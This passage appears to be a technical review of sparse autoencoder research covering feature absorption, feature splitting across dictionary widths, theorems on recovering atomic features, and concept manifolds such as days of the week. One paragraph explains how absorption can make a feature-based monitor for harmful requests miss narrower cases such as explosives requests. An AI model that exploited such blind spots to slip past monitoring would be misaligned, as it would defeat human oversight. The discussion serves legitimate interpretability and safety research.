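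Absorption also appeared in a toy version of a TopK SAE. Forcing each feature to use the same weights for encoding and decoding prevented it in the L1 toy models, because absorption requires $a - c$ in the parent's encoder and $a$ in its decoder. But reconstruction was then no longer perfect when there were more concepts than dimensions. Toy models with ten concepts or fewer are also weak evidence about how language models would behave.

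### Why a parent and child can't both keep their own features

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* works out more generally which features can coexist in a dictionary that no small change would improve. The theory covers an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty, whose features can take any nonnegative activations, including ones that a simple encoder couldn't compute.

The result for two features follows from a short calculation. Let the parent have direction $a$ and activation $z$, and let the child have direction $c$, activation $w$ and average activation $\bar{w}$. The angle between the directions is $\theta$. Now absorb a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, by lowering the parent's activation by $\varepsilon w$ and adding $\varepsilon a$ to the child's direction. The reconstruction stays the same, and the parent's average activation falls by $\varepsilon \bar{w}$. The child's direction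 is now longer by a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta$, and scaling it back to length 1 raises the child's average activation by $\varepsilon \bar{w}\cos\theta$. The net saving is

$$\varepsilon\,\bar{w}\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The change has another cost only if the child sometimes fires while the parent is off. On those inputs the parent's activation would become negative, which isn't allowed. Avoiding that means raising the parent's activation on every input by $\varepsilon$ times the highest value that $w$ reaches while the parent is off, with the decoder's constant offset canceling the effect on the reconstruction. The two features are stable against this change only if the cost is at least as large as the saving:

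$$1 - \cos\theta \;\leq\; \frac{\max\{\,w(x) : z(x) = 0\,\}}{\bar{w}}$$

In words, the child must sometimes fire while the parent is off, and the further apart their directions are, the more strongly it must do so. The same has to hold with the two features swapped. For a whole dictionary, the condition on feature $d$ is

$$\big(1 - \cos\theta_{dj}\big)_{j} \;\in\; \mathrm{conv}\left\{ \left(\frac{f_j(x)}{\bar{f}_j}\right)_{j} : f_d(x) = 0 \right\}.$$

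The left side is a list with one number for every other feature $j$. Each input where $d$ is off also gives a list, which contains each of those features' activations divided by that feature's average. The right side is the set of all weighted averages of these lists, and the list on the left must be in that set.

A "labrador" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature does can't meet this condition unless the two directions are identical, because it never fires while "dog" is off and the right side of the two-feature version is therefore 0. The earlier example also fails when each concept has its own feature, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. After absorption, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.71, so the left side is about 0.29. The child now fires at 1.414 while the parent is off, compared with an average of 0.01414, so the right side is 100 and the condition holds. The swapped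 version also holds, with a right side of about 11.

Features easily satisfy a sparsity constraint if they are mutually exclusive and each is off most of the time. A parent feature and its children can be turned into such features in two ways. Splitting drops the "dog" feature and gives every breed its own. Absorption keeps a general feature but restricts it to dogs that none of the narrower features cover, so it is a form of splitting in which one category is "all other dogs". Absorption needs fewer features, which may be why general features with gaps are common at practical widths. The theory predicts that in a dictionary of unlimited width, splitting would continue until every input needed only one feature.

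Test results from an SAE for GPT-2 small agree with the theory. Among 3,700 frequently active features, or about 14 million ordered pairs, no pair broke the condition on text like the training data, although some did on unfamiliar data such as code. But the test is lenient, since a pair can pass if the child fires without the parent on just one token. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and passing doesn't rule out partial absorption, as the toy model with 5% of lone children shows.

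### A second meaning of absorption

Some newer work uses the word for the opposite outcome, in which the parent's direction replaces the children's features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ children that are active at the same time. Each child consists of a shared parent direction plus a part of its own with size $\alpha$. The penalty is a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each active feature. Using a feature for each child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper once $\lambda$ exceeds

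$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With three active children and $\alpha = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.54. With one active child there is no threshold, because both solutions use one feature and only the parent leaves an error. The formula doesn't explain what happens to "short", because a token contains only one word. In simulations, though, TopK SAEs switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their meaning of "absorption" from the one that Chanin and colleagues measure. The text below uses the word in its original sense, for gaps in a general feature.

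### Accurate descriptions with missing exceptions

A language model usually writes a feature's description from texts where the feature fires. The test that Karvonen and colleagues outline then checks the description against other texts where the feature fires and some random texts.

For feature 6510, every example would show a word starting with S. The word "short" would enter the test only if a random text contained it, so the label "words starting with S" would probably get a high score. The label "the word short" for feature 1085 would also score well because it correctly describes when the feature fires, but it would omit that the feature's direction also carries spelling information. Karvonen and colleagues found that description scores generally rose with dictionary width while absorption got worse, so a better average score doesn't mean that the general features have fewer gaps.

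*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looked for missed cases directly. They gave a language model texts that activate a feature, but no description of the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They tested 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. 82 of them (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

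Human raters compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. They judged 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating texts, so the failures don't seem to come from poorly written test texts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, across seven types of SAE.

Absorption is only one possible cause of low sensitivity, and Tian and colleagues don't measure how much of the low sensitivity comes from absorption. Their test could also miss typical cases of absorption. A language model that imitates examples of S words may never write "short", and a feature that fails to fire on a few words in a hundred would still score close to 1. So the 6% shows that a feature with a good description can still miss many of the cases it should fire on, but it isn't an estimate of how many features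 have absorption.

### When the gaps matter

Absorption is an efficient code if the aim is only to rebuild activations. Every labrador is a dog, so activating both a labrador feature and a dog feature is redundant. The reconstruction still contains the information, and a classifier that uses many features together can recover it. Someone studying what the model represents about the single word "short" also loses little, provided they look at the feature's direction as well as its label.

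The gaps become a problem when someone assumes a concept is absent because its feature didn't fire. Suppose a developer monitors a model with a feature for harmful requests, and the dictionary also has a narrower feature for requests about explosives. If the narrower feature has absorbed the general one, the monitor misses those requests. The missed cases may well include common ones, since absorption increases sparsity most for common narrow concepts, which are also the most likely to have their own features. Chanin and colleagues warn about high-stakes uses like this, and about attempts to trace a model's computation through a small set of features, because absorption can spread one concept over many features.

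Absorption can also make interventions uneven. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B gave for a word by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and activating the feature for another letter. In the best SAEs this had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption is a plausible reason, since turning off a feature that isn't firing does nothing. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes, though.

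If a concept has labeled examples, one can check for gaps by training a probe and looking for other features that supply the concept's direction. But the probe would then often be the better detector, as it was in the first-letter tests. Gaps are harder to find for concepts without reliable labels, such as deception, where an SAE would be most useful. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the asymmetry that absorption leaves in the weights, where the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction and the child's decoder adds the parent's direction. This might also help to reconstruct which concepts are parents of which, although they caution that the asymmetry can have other causes.

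## Does splitting end in a stable set of features?

At the widths tried so far, wider dictionaries tend to show more splitting and absorption. If that continued forever, the general features in a dictionary would depend mostly on its size. Two theories from 2026 differ on whether it does. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that under an L1 penalty, splitting continues until no input needs more than one feature. Peng and colleagues argue that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, wider dictionaries recover more of that set, including the general ones.

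### One feature for each ray

Dorrell's idealized SAE can use any nonnegative activations, and its loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the total activation.

Suppose an activation, measured from the decoder's constant offset $b$, consists of 3 units of "dog" and 4 units of "asleep", with the two directions at right angles. Rebuilding it from those two features takes 7 units of activation. But the vector is only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ long, so a single feature pointing straight along it rebuilds it just as well with 5 units. The same is true of any two features with different directions, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. If a dictionary has room for another feature, it can therefore always reduce the total activation needed for an input that activates two features, without rebuilding that input any less accurately.

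The new feature also fits an input with 6 units of "dog" and 8 of "asleep", where it fires at 10, but not one with 4 of "dog" and 3 of "asleep", which points in a different direction. Inputs can share a feature without extra error only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at $b$. With unlimited width, the optimum is one feature for each ray.

Inputs very close to the offset $b$ need no feature. For an input at distance $r$ from $b$, the best activation $a$ minimizes $(r-a)^2 + 2\lambda a$, which gives $a = r - \lambda$, or zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$. The position of $b$ also determines which inputs lie in the same direction from it. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the total activation is the sum of the distances from $b$ to the inputs, so the best offset is the point that minimizes this sum, the geometric median.

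How far splitting goes therefore depends on the shape of the data. Dorrell trained a 30-feature dictionary on points forming a cross, and only four features fired, one for each arm. A quantity that varies along a single line needs two features pointing in opposite directions, or only one if more than half of the inputs share its lowest value. This would explain the pairs of opposite features firing on 10% to 50% of tokens that earlier researchers found in SAEs for Gemma 2.

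A language model's activations are unlikely to fall on a few rays. If the strengths of different concepts vary independently, almost every input has its own mixture of them, so it lies on its own ray. The optimal dictionary is then close to a list of the training inputs, and more data would make the list longer. Splitting ends on a finite dataset, but the resulting dictionary is of little use for describing new text.

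No real dictionary is near this limit. Dorrell proves that training can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum once the width reaches $N(N+1)/2$ for $N$ inputs, which is about 500 billion features for a million activations. More practically, adding a feature improves a locally optimal dictionary as long as some input's reconstruction error is longer than $\lambda$. For a concept that fills a whole subspace, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a dictionary under an L1 penalty is not at a local optimum if its spare features merely duplicate others. So training favors new directions at ordinary widths too.

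### Why atomic features would be unique

Peng and colleagues begin with an assumption about the model rather than the SAE. They suppose that there are $M$ atomic directions $a_i$, each of length 1, and that every activation is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

in which no $z_i$ is negative and at most $K$ of them are nonzero. This makes precise the linear representation hypothesis, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, divide into two claims: that models store features linearly, and that one can also read them out linearly.

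Recovering the $z_i$ from the activation requires a condition on the directions. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries must satisfy

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i a_i \Big\rVert \;\geq\; \gamma\,\lVert v \rVert.$$

This means that no small group of directions comes close to canceling out. Two different sets of atomic activations therefore can't produce the same vector, because subtracting one set from the other would leave at most $2K$ directions with nonzero weights, and those weighted directions would sum to zero.

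The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that meets this condition and rebuilds every activation exactly. It also assumes that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in the data, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary must use at least $K$ features on some inputs, and one with fewer than $M$ features must use at least $2K$ on some inputs. The only exact dictionary with $M$ features and $K$ active at a time is the atomic one, apart from the order of its features.

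The case $K = 2$ shows why. Inputs that contain "tree" and "sidewalk" in all proportions fill a plane. The rival dictionary can only represent inputs in planes spanned by pairs of its features. Any other plane meets the tree–sidewalk plane in at most a line, and finitely many lines can't fill a plane, so one of the rival's pairs must span exactly the tree–sidewalk plane. Another pair must likewise span the plane of "tree" and "car". These two planes meet in the "tree" direction, so the two pairs must share a feature pointing along "tree". For smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues use a counting argument. With fewer than $2K$ active features, one can pair every atom with a different feature of the rival, so the rival needs at least $M$ features.

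The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with more than $M$ features and $K$ active, which is where Dorrell's argument for further splitting would apply. It also requires exact reconstruction, which no trained SAE achieves.

### The recovery principle

A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with dictionaries that are too narrow for all the atoms and only approximate the training data. It keeps the first assumption about the model and adds several more:

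- The dictionary allows exactly $K$ active features, meets the same condition on its directions as the atoms, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible at its width.
- Every input has exactly $K$ active atoms.
- When one atom is active, any other given atom is absent at least a fixed share of the time.
- Whichever atoms occur together, their strengths cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and no combination of strengths is extremely rare or extremely common.

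Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active. The tail mass of a dictionary with $m$ features is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit into it,

$$T(m) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{M} p_i.$$

The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers atom $i$, both its direction and the inputs on which it fires, whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ depends on the other assumptions and on how accurate the recovery must be, but not on $m$ or $M$.

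The tail mass matters because a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms has error at most $K\,T(m)$, and the trained dictionary's error can exceed that by at most a constant factor. If atom $i$ is much more common than the tail, the trained dictionary must therefore have low error on most of the inputs that contain it. On those inputs, an approximate version of the argument about planes applies, and comparing different groups of atoms that include $i$ singles out one feature close to $a_i$. This comparison would fail for two atoms that always occur together, so the theorem assumes that each atom in any pair sometimes appears without the other.

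The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atom $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the theorem covers only the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. Even with $C = 1$, that is 64 atoms at width 4,096 and 362 at width 131,072. If frequencies fall no faster than $1/i$, the theorem may cover no atoms. In simulations, trained SAEs do much better than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 known atoms, with eight active on each input, and trained TopK SAEs of several widths. When the SAEs also had eight active features, an average of 94% to 96% of features had a match by activation in every wider dictionary, even with the similarity cut-off raised to 0.8.

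A child concept that occurs only with its parent violates the assumption that every atom sometimes appears without any given other atom. A third theorem covers this case for families of one parent and two children. Each input activates a fixed number of families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. Each child must appear in at least a fixed share of the family's appearances, whichever other families are present, and any other given family must be absent a fixed share of the time. The strengths again vary over the whole range. A dictionary of width $m$ then recovers all three members of every family whose frequency is at least $C$ times the tail mass beyond the $m/3$ most common families.

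This version guarantees only that the right features fire on the right inputs. Their directions may differ, since a child's direction can tilt away from its parent's without changing the reconstruction. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about strengths. Absorption lowers the parent feature's activation in proportion to the child's strength. If the child is sometimes far stronger than the parent, exact absorption is impossible because the parent's activation would have to be negative, which isn't allowed.

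### Persistence across widths and training data

The theory predicts that many features will persist as dictionaries get wider, that dictionaries trained on different data will share features, and that sufficiently wide dictionaries will contain both parent and child features.

Peng and colleagues tested all three with TopK SAEs on their two embedding models, here called Gemini and Nemotron, using about 90 million text embeddings from each. The SAEs have nine widths, from 512 to 131,072. The number of active features, $k$, increases with width, from 32 at widths up to 4,096 to 64 at the middle widths and 128 at the two largest.

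At width 4,096, about 70% of the features persist by direction in both models. For Gemini, the results at three widths, including two controls, are:

| Width and $k$ | Persistent features | Persistent features if $k$ is 128 in this dictionary | Features matched after retraining with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, $k=32$ | 59.2% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096, $k=32$ | 72.6% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768, $k=64$ | 48.5% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

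The number of persistent features grows with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts, but their share of the dictionary is highest at width 4,096. The last column suggests that features lack matches for different reasons at different widths. At width 512, nearly every feature reappears when training is repeated, but four in ten have no match in at least one wider dictionary. Many of these are probably blends that a narrow dictionary reliably learns and a wider one replaces. At width 32,768, almost half of the features don't reappear at the same width, so the low persistence there may be due more to variation between training runs than to splitting.

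The theory also predicts that common features persist more often than rare ones. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 82% of the time for Gemini and 82% to 92% for Nemotron. This fits the recovery principle, but the same pattern could appear even if there were no atoms, because a rare feature has fewer training examples and its direction might therefore vary more between dictionaries.

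Peng and colleagues also compared the SAEs with k-means, a method that assigns each text to exactly one cluster. This resembles Dorrell's limit, where each input activates at most one feature. As the number of clusters grew, all of them became smaller, while wider SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added many narrow ones. The researchers point out that part of this difference is arithmetic, because the widest SAE can use up to 128 features for every text. Its average feature can therefore be much more common than the average cluster among 131,072.

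To test whether SAEs trained on different data share features, they trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five mixtures: all the datasets, those built from Wikipedia, those not built from it, and two random groups. Between 26% and 59% of feature directions had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture. For principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Features that were common in both mixtures were much more likely to match.

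Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, though. When two of them capture nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can rotate both, so few might match even between similar datasets. Retraining on the same data would be a stricter comparison. That gave 87.0% at width 4,096 and 54.5% at width 32,768, but there is no reported figure for width 16,384. The overlap of 26% to 59% is good evidence that dictionaries share something across datasets, but it's hard to tell how many features were lost because the data changed.

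### Parent features that disappear and return

To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used hierarchies with known labels: the first one and two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities and towns, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the single feature and firing threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data, and tested it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest widths. When the input was only a place's name, no width had a feature that reliably detected its continent, so the researchers instead embedded questions that asked which continent the place was in.

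Some parent features disappeared at middle widths and came back later. The clearest example is the feature for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of test words on which the broadest "a" feature they list fires, for four two-letter beginnings:

| Width and $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, $k=32$ | 100% | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048, $k=32$ | 100% | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
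| 131,072, $k=128$ | 100% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

At width 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the missing words, and the direction of each includes part of the "a" direction. At width 131,072, the dictionary has a general "a" feature and a feature for each of the four beginnings.

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", every pet is a cat or a dog, and all strengths are 1. If the dictionary has one feature for these atoms, the best direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and "dog", and the feature fires on all pets. With two features, the best directions are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", which rebuild every input exactly, but neither feature fires on all pets. With three features, the dictionary can have one for each atom, so one feature again fires on all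 pets.

However, the third feature doesn't reduce the error in this example, because the other two already reconstruct everything. It helps only if the strengths vary. On an input with 1 unit of "pet" and 0.5 of "cat", the mixed feature reconstructs 0.75 of each and leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate features leave none. But separating them requires two active features instead of one, so the parent can return only if the dictionary allows enough active features.

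The researchers tested this by training dictionaries of widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 with $k = 128$, the value used for the two wider dictionaries. With $k$ equal at all five widths, the dip in the "a" feature's score disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features.

In the main series, $k$ rises from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries get wider, so the "a" feature may have returned because more features could be active, not because the dictionary was wider. Training a dictionary of width 131,072 with $k = 32$ would help to separate the two explanations, but Peng and colleagues didn't do this. They also didn't train one with $k = 128$ at width 2,048, where the "a" feature had large gaps. The experiment gives stronger evidence that parents and children can coexist when enough features may fire than it gives that widening a dictionary eventually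 restores a lost parent. If a dictionary lacks a general feature, allowing more active features is probably worth trying before changing the width.

Raising $k$ to 128 in the narrower dictionaries lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons across the two models, by about 6 to 16 percentage points. A likely reason is that a narrow dictionary has room only for the most common atoms, and few of those occur in any one text. The rest of the $k$ slots then go to mixtures that reduce the leftover error. The theory assumes the same $K$ at every width, but in practice the best $k$ seems to rise with width.

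### How far the theories conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of sparsity penalty. With pets of equal strength, mixed features reduce total activation, as absorption does, so they lower an L1 penalty at any width. If the strengths vary, Dorrell's argument supports more mixed features, one for each proportion. With a fixed $k$, using fewer than $k$ features doesn't lower the loss, so further splitting doesn't help once the atoms can reconstruct everything. Each theory can be correct for its own loss, and in both, pressure for sparsity causes splitting.

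An L1 penalty doesn't always hide atoms. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under strong enough conditions, minimizing total activation finds exactly the right atoms for each input. But the proof takes the set of atoms as given, while Dorrell's argument depends on being free to add combined directions.

A fixed $k$ doesn't prevent endless splitting by itself either, because a dictionary with a separate feature for every training input also has no error. Peng and colleagues exclude such a dictionary through their condition on directions, which forces any two of them to have a cosine similarity of at most $1 - \gamma^2$. The condition also excludes a dictionary that contains "dog", "asleep" and the combination from Dorrell's argument, because 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second minus the third is exactly zero. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce any such condition,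 so the theorems describe what well-separated dictionaries must contain, and whether training produces them is an empirical question. Some evidence suggests that it can. Among the features chosen for "a" and its two-letter beginnings, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, although $k$ also doubled between the two.

Recovery also depends on sparsity in other theories. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best solutions recover the true features and that absorption appears in inferior local optima. If so, better optimization could remove absorption. But Dorrell notes that the proof uses an approximate loss, valid only when features are sparse enough, and that absorption lowers the plain L1 loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui,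 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

The theories also differ over what counts as a parent. Dorrell's instability result applies to a child that never fires without its parent. When Peng and colleagues searched their widest Gemini dictionary for parent–child pairs, they required the parent to fire on roughly 70% or more of the texts where the child did. They found 114,762 pairs, including chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". Dorrell's theory also allows a child to coexist with its parent if the child sometimes fires alone and does so strongly enough. Even the restored "a" feature misses 5% of "ab" words. So these hierarchies neither contradict Dorrell nor show that a dictionary can keep a parent that fires whenever its child does under an L1 penalty.

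The largest gap in the evidence is that Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which summarize a whole text in one vector. They suggest testing the residual streams of language models next. Existing results for language models are mixed. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept was likely to have a feature once it was common enough, which fits the recovery principle. But the number of San Francisco features grew from one to eleven as the dictionaries widened. Peng and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty was too strong there, and that those features are molecules that share an atom. They didn't train with a weaker penalty to test this.

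*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes in a transformer, though one trained on molecules. In its early layers, over 80% of the features in a smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some feature in a larger one. In other layers, the dictionaries were still similar overall, but fewer features had a clear one-to-one match, which may be a sign of splitting. Whether splitting ends in a stable set of features could therefore depend on the layer.

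## Continuous concepts as one shared subspace or many local detectors

Peng and colleagues assume that every atomic feature is a single direction, and a standard SAE can't learn any other kind. A single direction suits a concept that is more or less present, such as legal language, better than it suits the day of the week, a color or a temperature, which have many values that shade into one another. These values often lie along a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a concept manifold. If an SAE divides the curve or surface among many features, the dictionary will look full of narrow concepts where the model has one broad one.

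### Why one direction isn't enough

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", that differed mainly in one value, and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. The days of the week formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colors formed a bowl-shaped surface organized by hue and lightness.

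These shapes affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation in small steps from the average activation for one temperature range to the average for the next, the probabilities of words like "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. A feature pointing towards Wednesday fires most strongly on Wednesday, but its activation is the same on Tuesday and Thursday, so it can't be used to distinguish those two days. A single angle specifies a day, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. Two directions would span that plane if activations could be negative, but SAE activations can't be. Two features therefore cover only the wedge between them, and covering the whole circle takes at least three.

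### Spanning a circle or tiling it

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold when one small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on it. The group should have about as many features as the subspace containing the manifold has dimensions. In tiling, the alternative, each feature responds to only part of the manifold. In the cleanest form of tiling, which they call shattering, these parts hardly overlap, as when each day has its own feature. Dilution is a mixture of tiling and capture. Several overlapping features fire at every point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group rebuilds all of it.

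Training favors tiling because a feature pointing straight at a point can reconstruct it with less total activation than features pointing to either side. For example, if three features have directions $a$, $b$ and $c$ spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, the point on the circle halfway between $a$ and $b$ is exactly $a + b$. Reconstructing it takes one unit each of $a$ and $b$, for a total activation of 2, while a feature pointing straight at it would need a total of only 1.

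With $n$ evenly spaced features, the average total over the circle is $\tan(\pi/n)\,/\,(\pi/n)$, which gives:

| Features on the circle | Highest total activation | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

All four dictionaries rebuild the circle perfectly, so the finer tilings have lower loss only because their L1 penalty is lower. The gains shrink quickly as the tiling gets finer, but a small gain on a very common concept can still reduce the total loss more than a feature for a rare concept would. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary with 100 million features in which only the most common concept was a manifold. When the loss on that concept fell slowly enough with each added feature, the dictionary represented only 3 million concepts.

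A TopK SAE doesn't pay for total activation, so it needs to tile only when it has too few slots. If the circle gets one slot, three features leave a squared error of up to 0.75, while twelve leave at most 0.07. With two slots, three features leave no error. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. Take a concept of strength $t$ that fills $d$ dimensions. If at most $k$ features may represent it on any one input, with $k$ smaller than $d$, then keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires at least

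$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

features, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If the error may be at most a tenth of the concept's strength and $k = 1$, the power in this bound is 10 for a circle's plane, 100 for three dimensions and 10,000 for five. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the concept needs only $d$ directions (or a few more if activations can't be negative).

Whether an SAE learns to tile a continuous concept with many local features also depends on its encoder and on whether the concept's strength varies. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling gradually as they added dozens of features. On some hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the SAEs could use at least 10,000. But when the points' distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, probably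 one for each direction along each axis. The researchers consider this case more realistic because a concept's strength normally varies. They call it probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

The likely reason is that a ReLU feature fires whenever the activation along its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. To fire on points at distance 0.5, a feature needs a threshold below 0.5. With that threshold, it also fires on every point at distance 2 that lies within about 75 degrees of its encoder direction, so it can't be a local detector. Tiling would still lower the L1 loss here, as Dorrell's argument about rays implies, but a ReLU encoder can't produce it. A TopK encoder could, because it selects features by comparing their activations, so the feature pointing closest to the input can be selected at any distance.

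### What trained dictionaries do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known manifolds. They made six variants of each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs of width 512 on two million such inputs, with $k$ ranging from 3 to 25. They then measured how well they could rebuild each shape from a small group of features, about as many as the shape's subspace has dimensions.

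This score peaked near $k = 4$. With fewer active features, unrelated shapes shared features and no group belonged clearly to one shape. With more, redundant features fired at each point (dilution).

The peak at $k = 4$ is surprising because it allows only one active feature per shape. The shapes take up 2.6 dimensions on average, so spanning four of them should take ten or eleven active features. The pattern of which features fired together was cleanest at $k$ between about 8 and 16, which fits that estimate better. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that sparsity matters than for any particular value of $k$. The same estimate can't be made for a language model, because nobody knows how many concepts are active or how many dimensions each one has.

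For Llama, the researchers trained SAEs of five types (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with widths of 32,768 and 65,536, and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so by this measure the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

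Individual features responded to particular days of the week or to limited ranges of years. Some year features responded instead to the last digit, so they fired on one year in every ten, and others carried information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 is narrow, but it is also general in that it applies in every decade.

The reconstructions still contain the shape, and it can look much the same in SAEs whose individual features differ. But the connection between a feature and the whole shape is lost. Someone reading the description of a "Tuesday" feature wouldn't learn that it covers one part of a circle, and steering with that feature alone could push an activation off the circle.

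### Finding the groups afterwards

If an SAE has spread a concept over many features, we may be able to work out which ones belong together, but the similarity of their directions is a poor guide. If seven features for the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.62, below the usual cut-off of 0.7, and the features farthest apart have a similarity of −0.90. Features that together capture a subspace may even be at right angles.

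Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each feature as $s_i = 1$ if it fires and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't, and fit the logarithm of a whole pattern's probability as

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other features. Features that capture a manifold should have positive couplings, and features that shatter it should have negative ones. A search for strong couplings of either sign can therefore find both kinds of group.

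The researchers compared five measures on nine features, the three most relevant to each of colors, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one feature fires given that another does both separated the three concepts well, but cosine similarity and Pearson correlation didn't. This was an easy test, since the researchers had used labels to choose the features. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias in a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

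Dilution makes such groups hard to find because it mixes positive and negative couplings. Features that respond to several things blur the pattern further. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround and recommend developing methods that learn geometric objects directly.

### Learning groups instead of single directions

Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) learn groups of directions from the start. The encoder computes a vector of several numbers, say six, for each group. It keeps the groups with the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its own direction and adds up the results.

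Numbers within a group can be negative, and using more of them takes up no extra slots. One group can therefore represent every point on a circle, and covering the circle with many local detectors would save no slots. An additional penalty on the singular values of the map from a group's input to its output discourages the group from using more dimensions than necessary.

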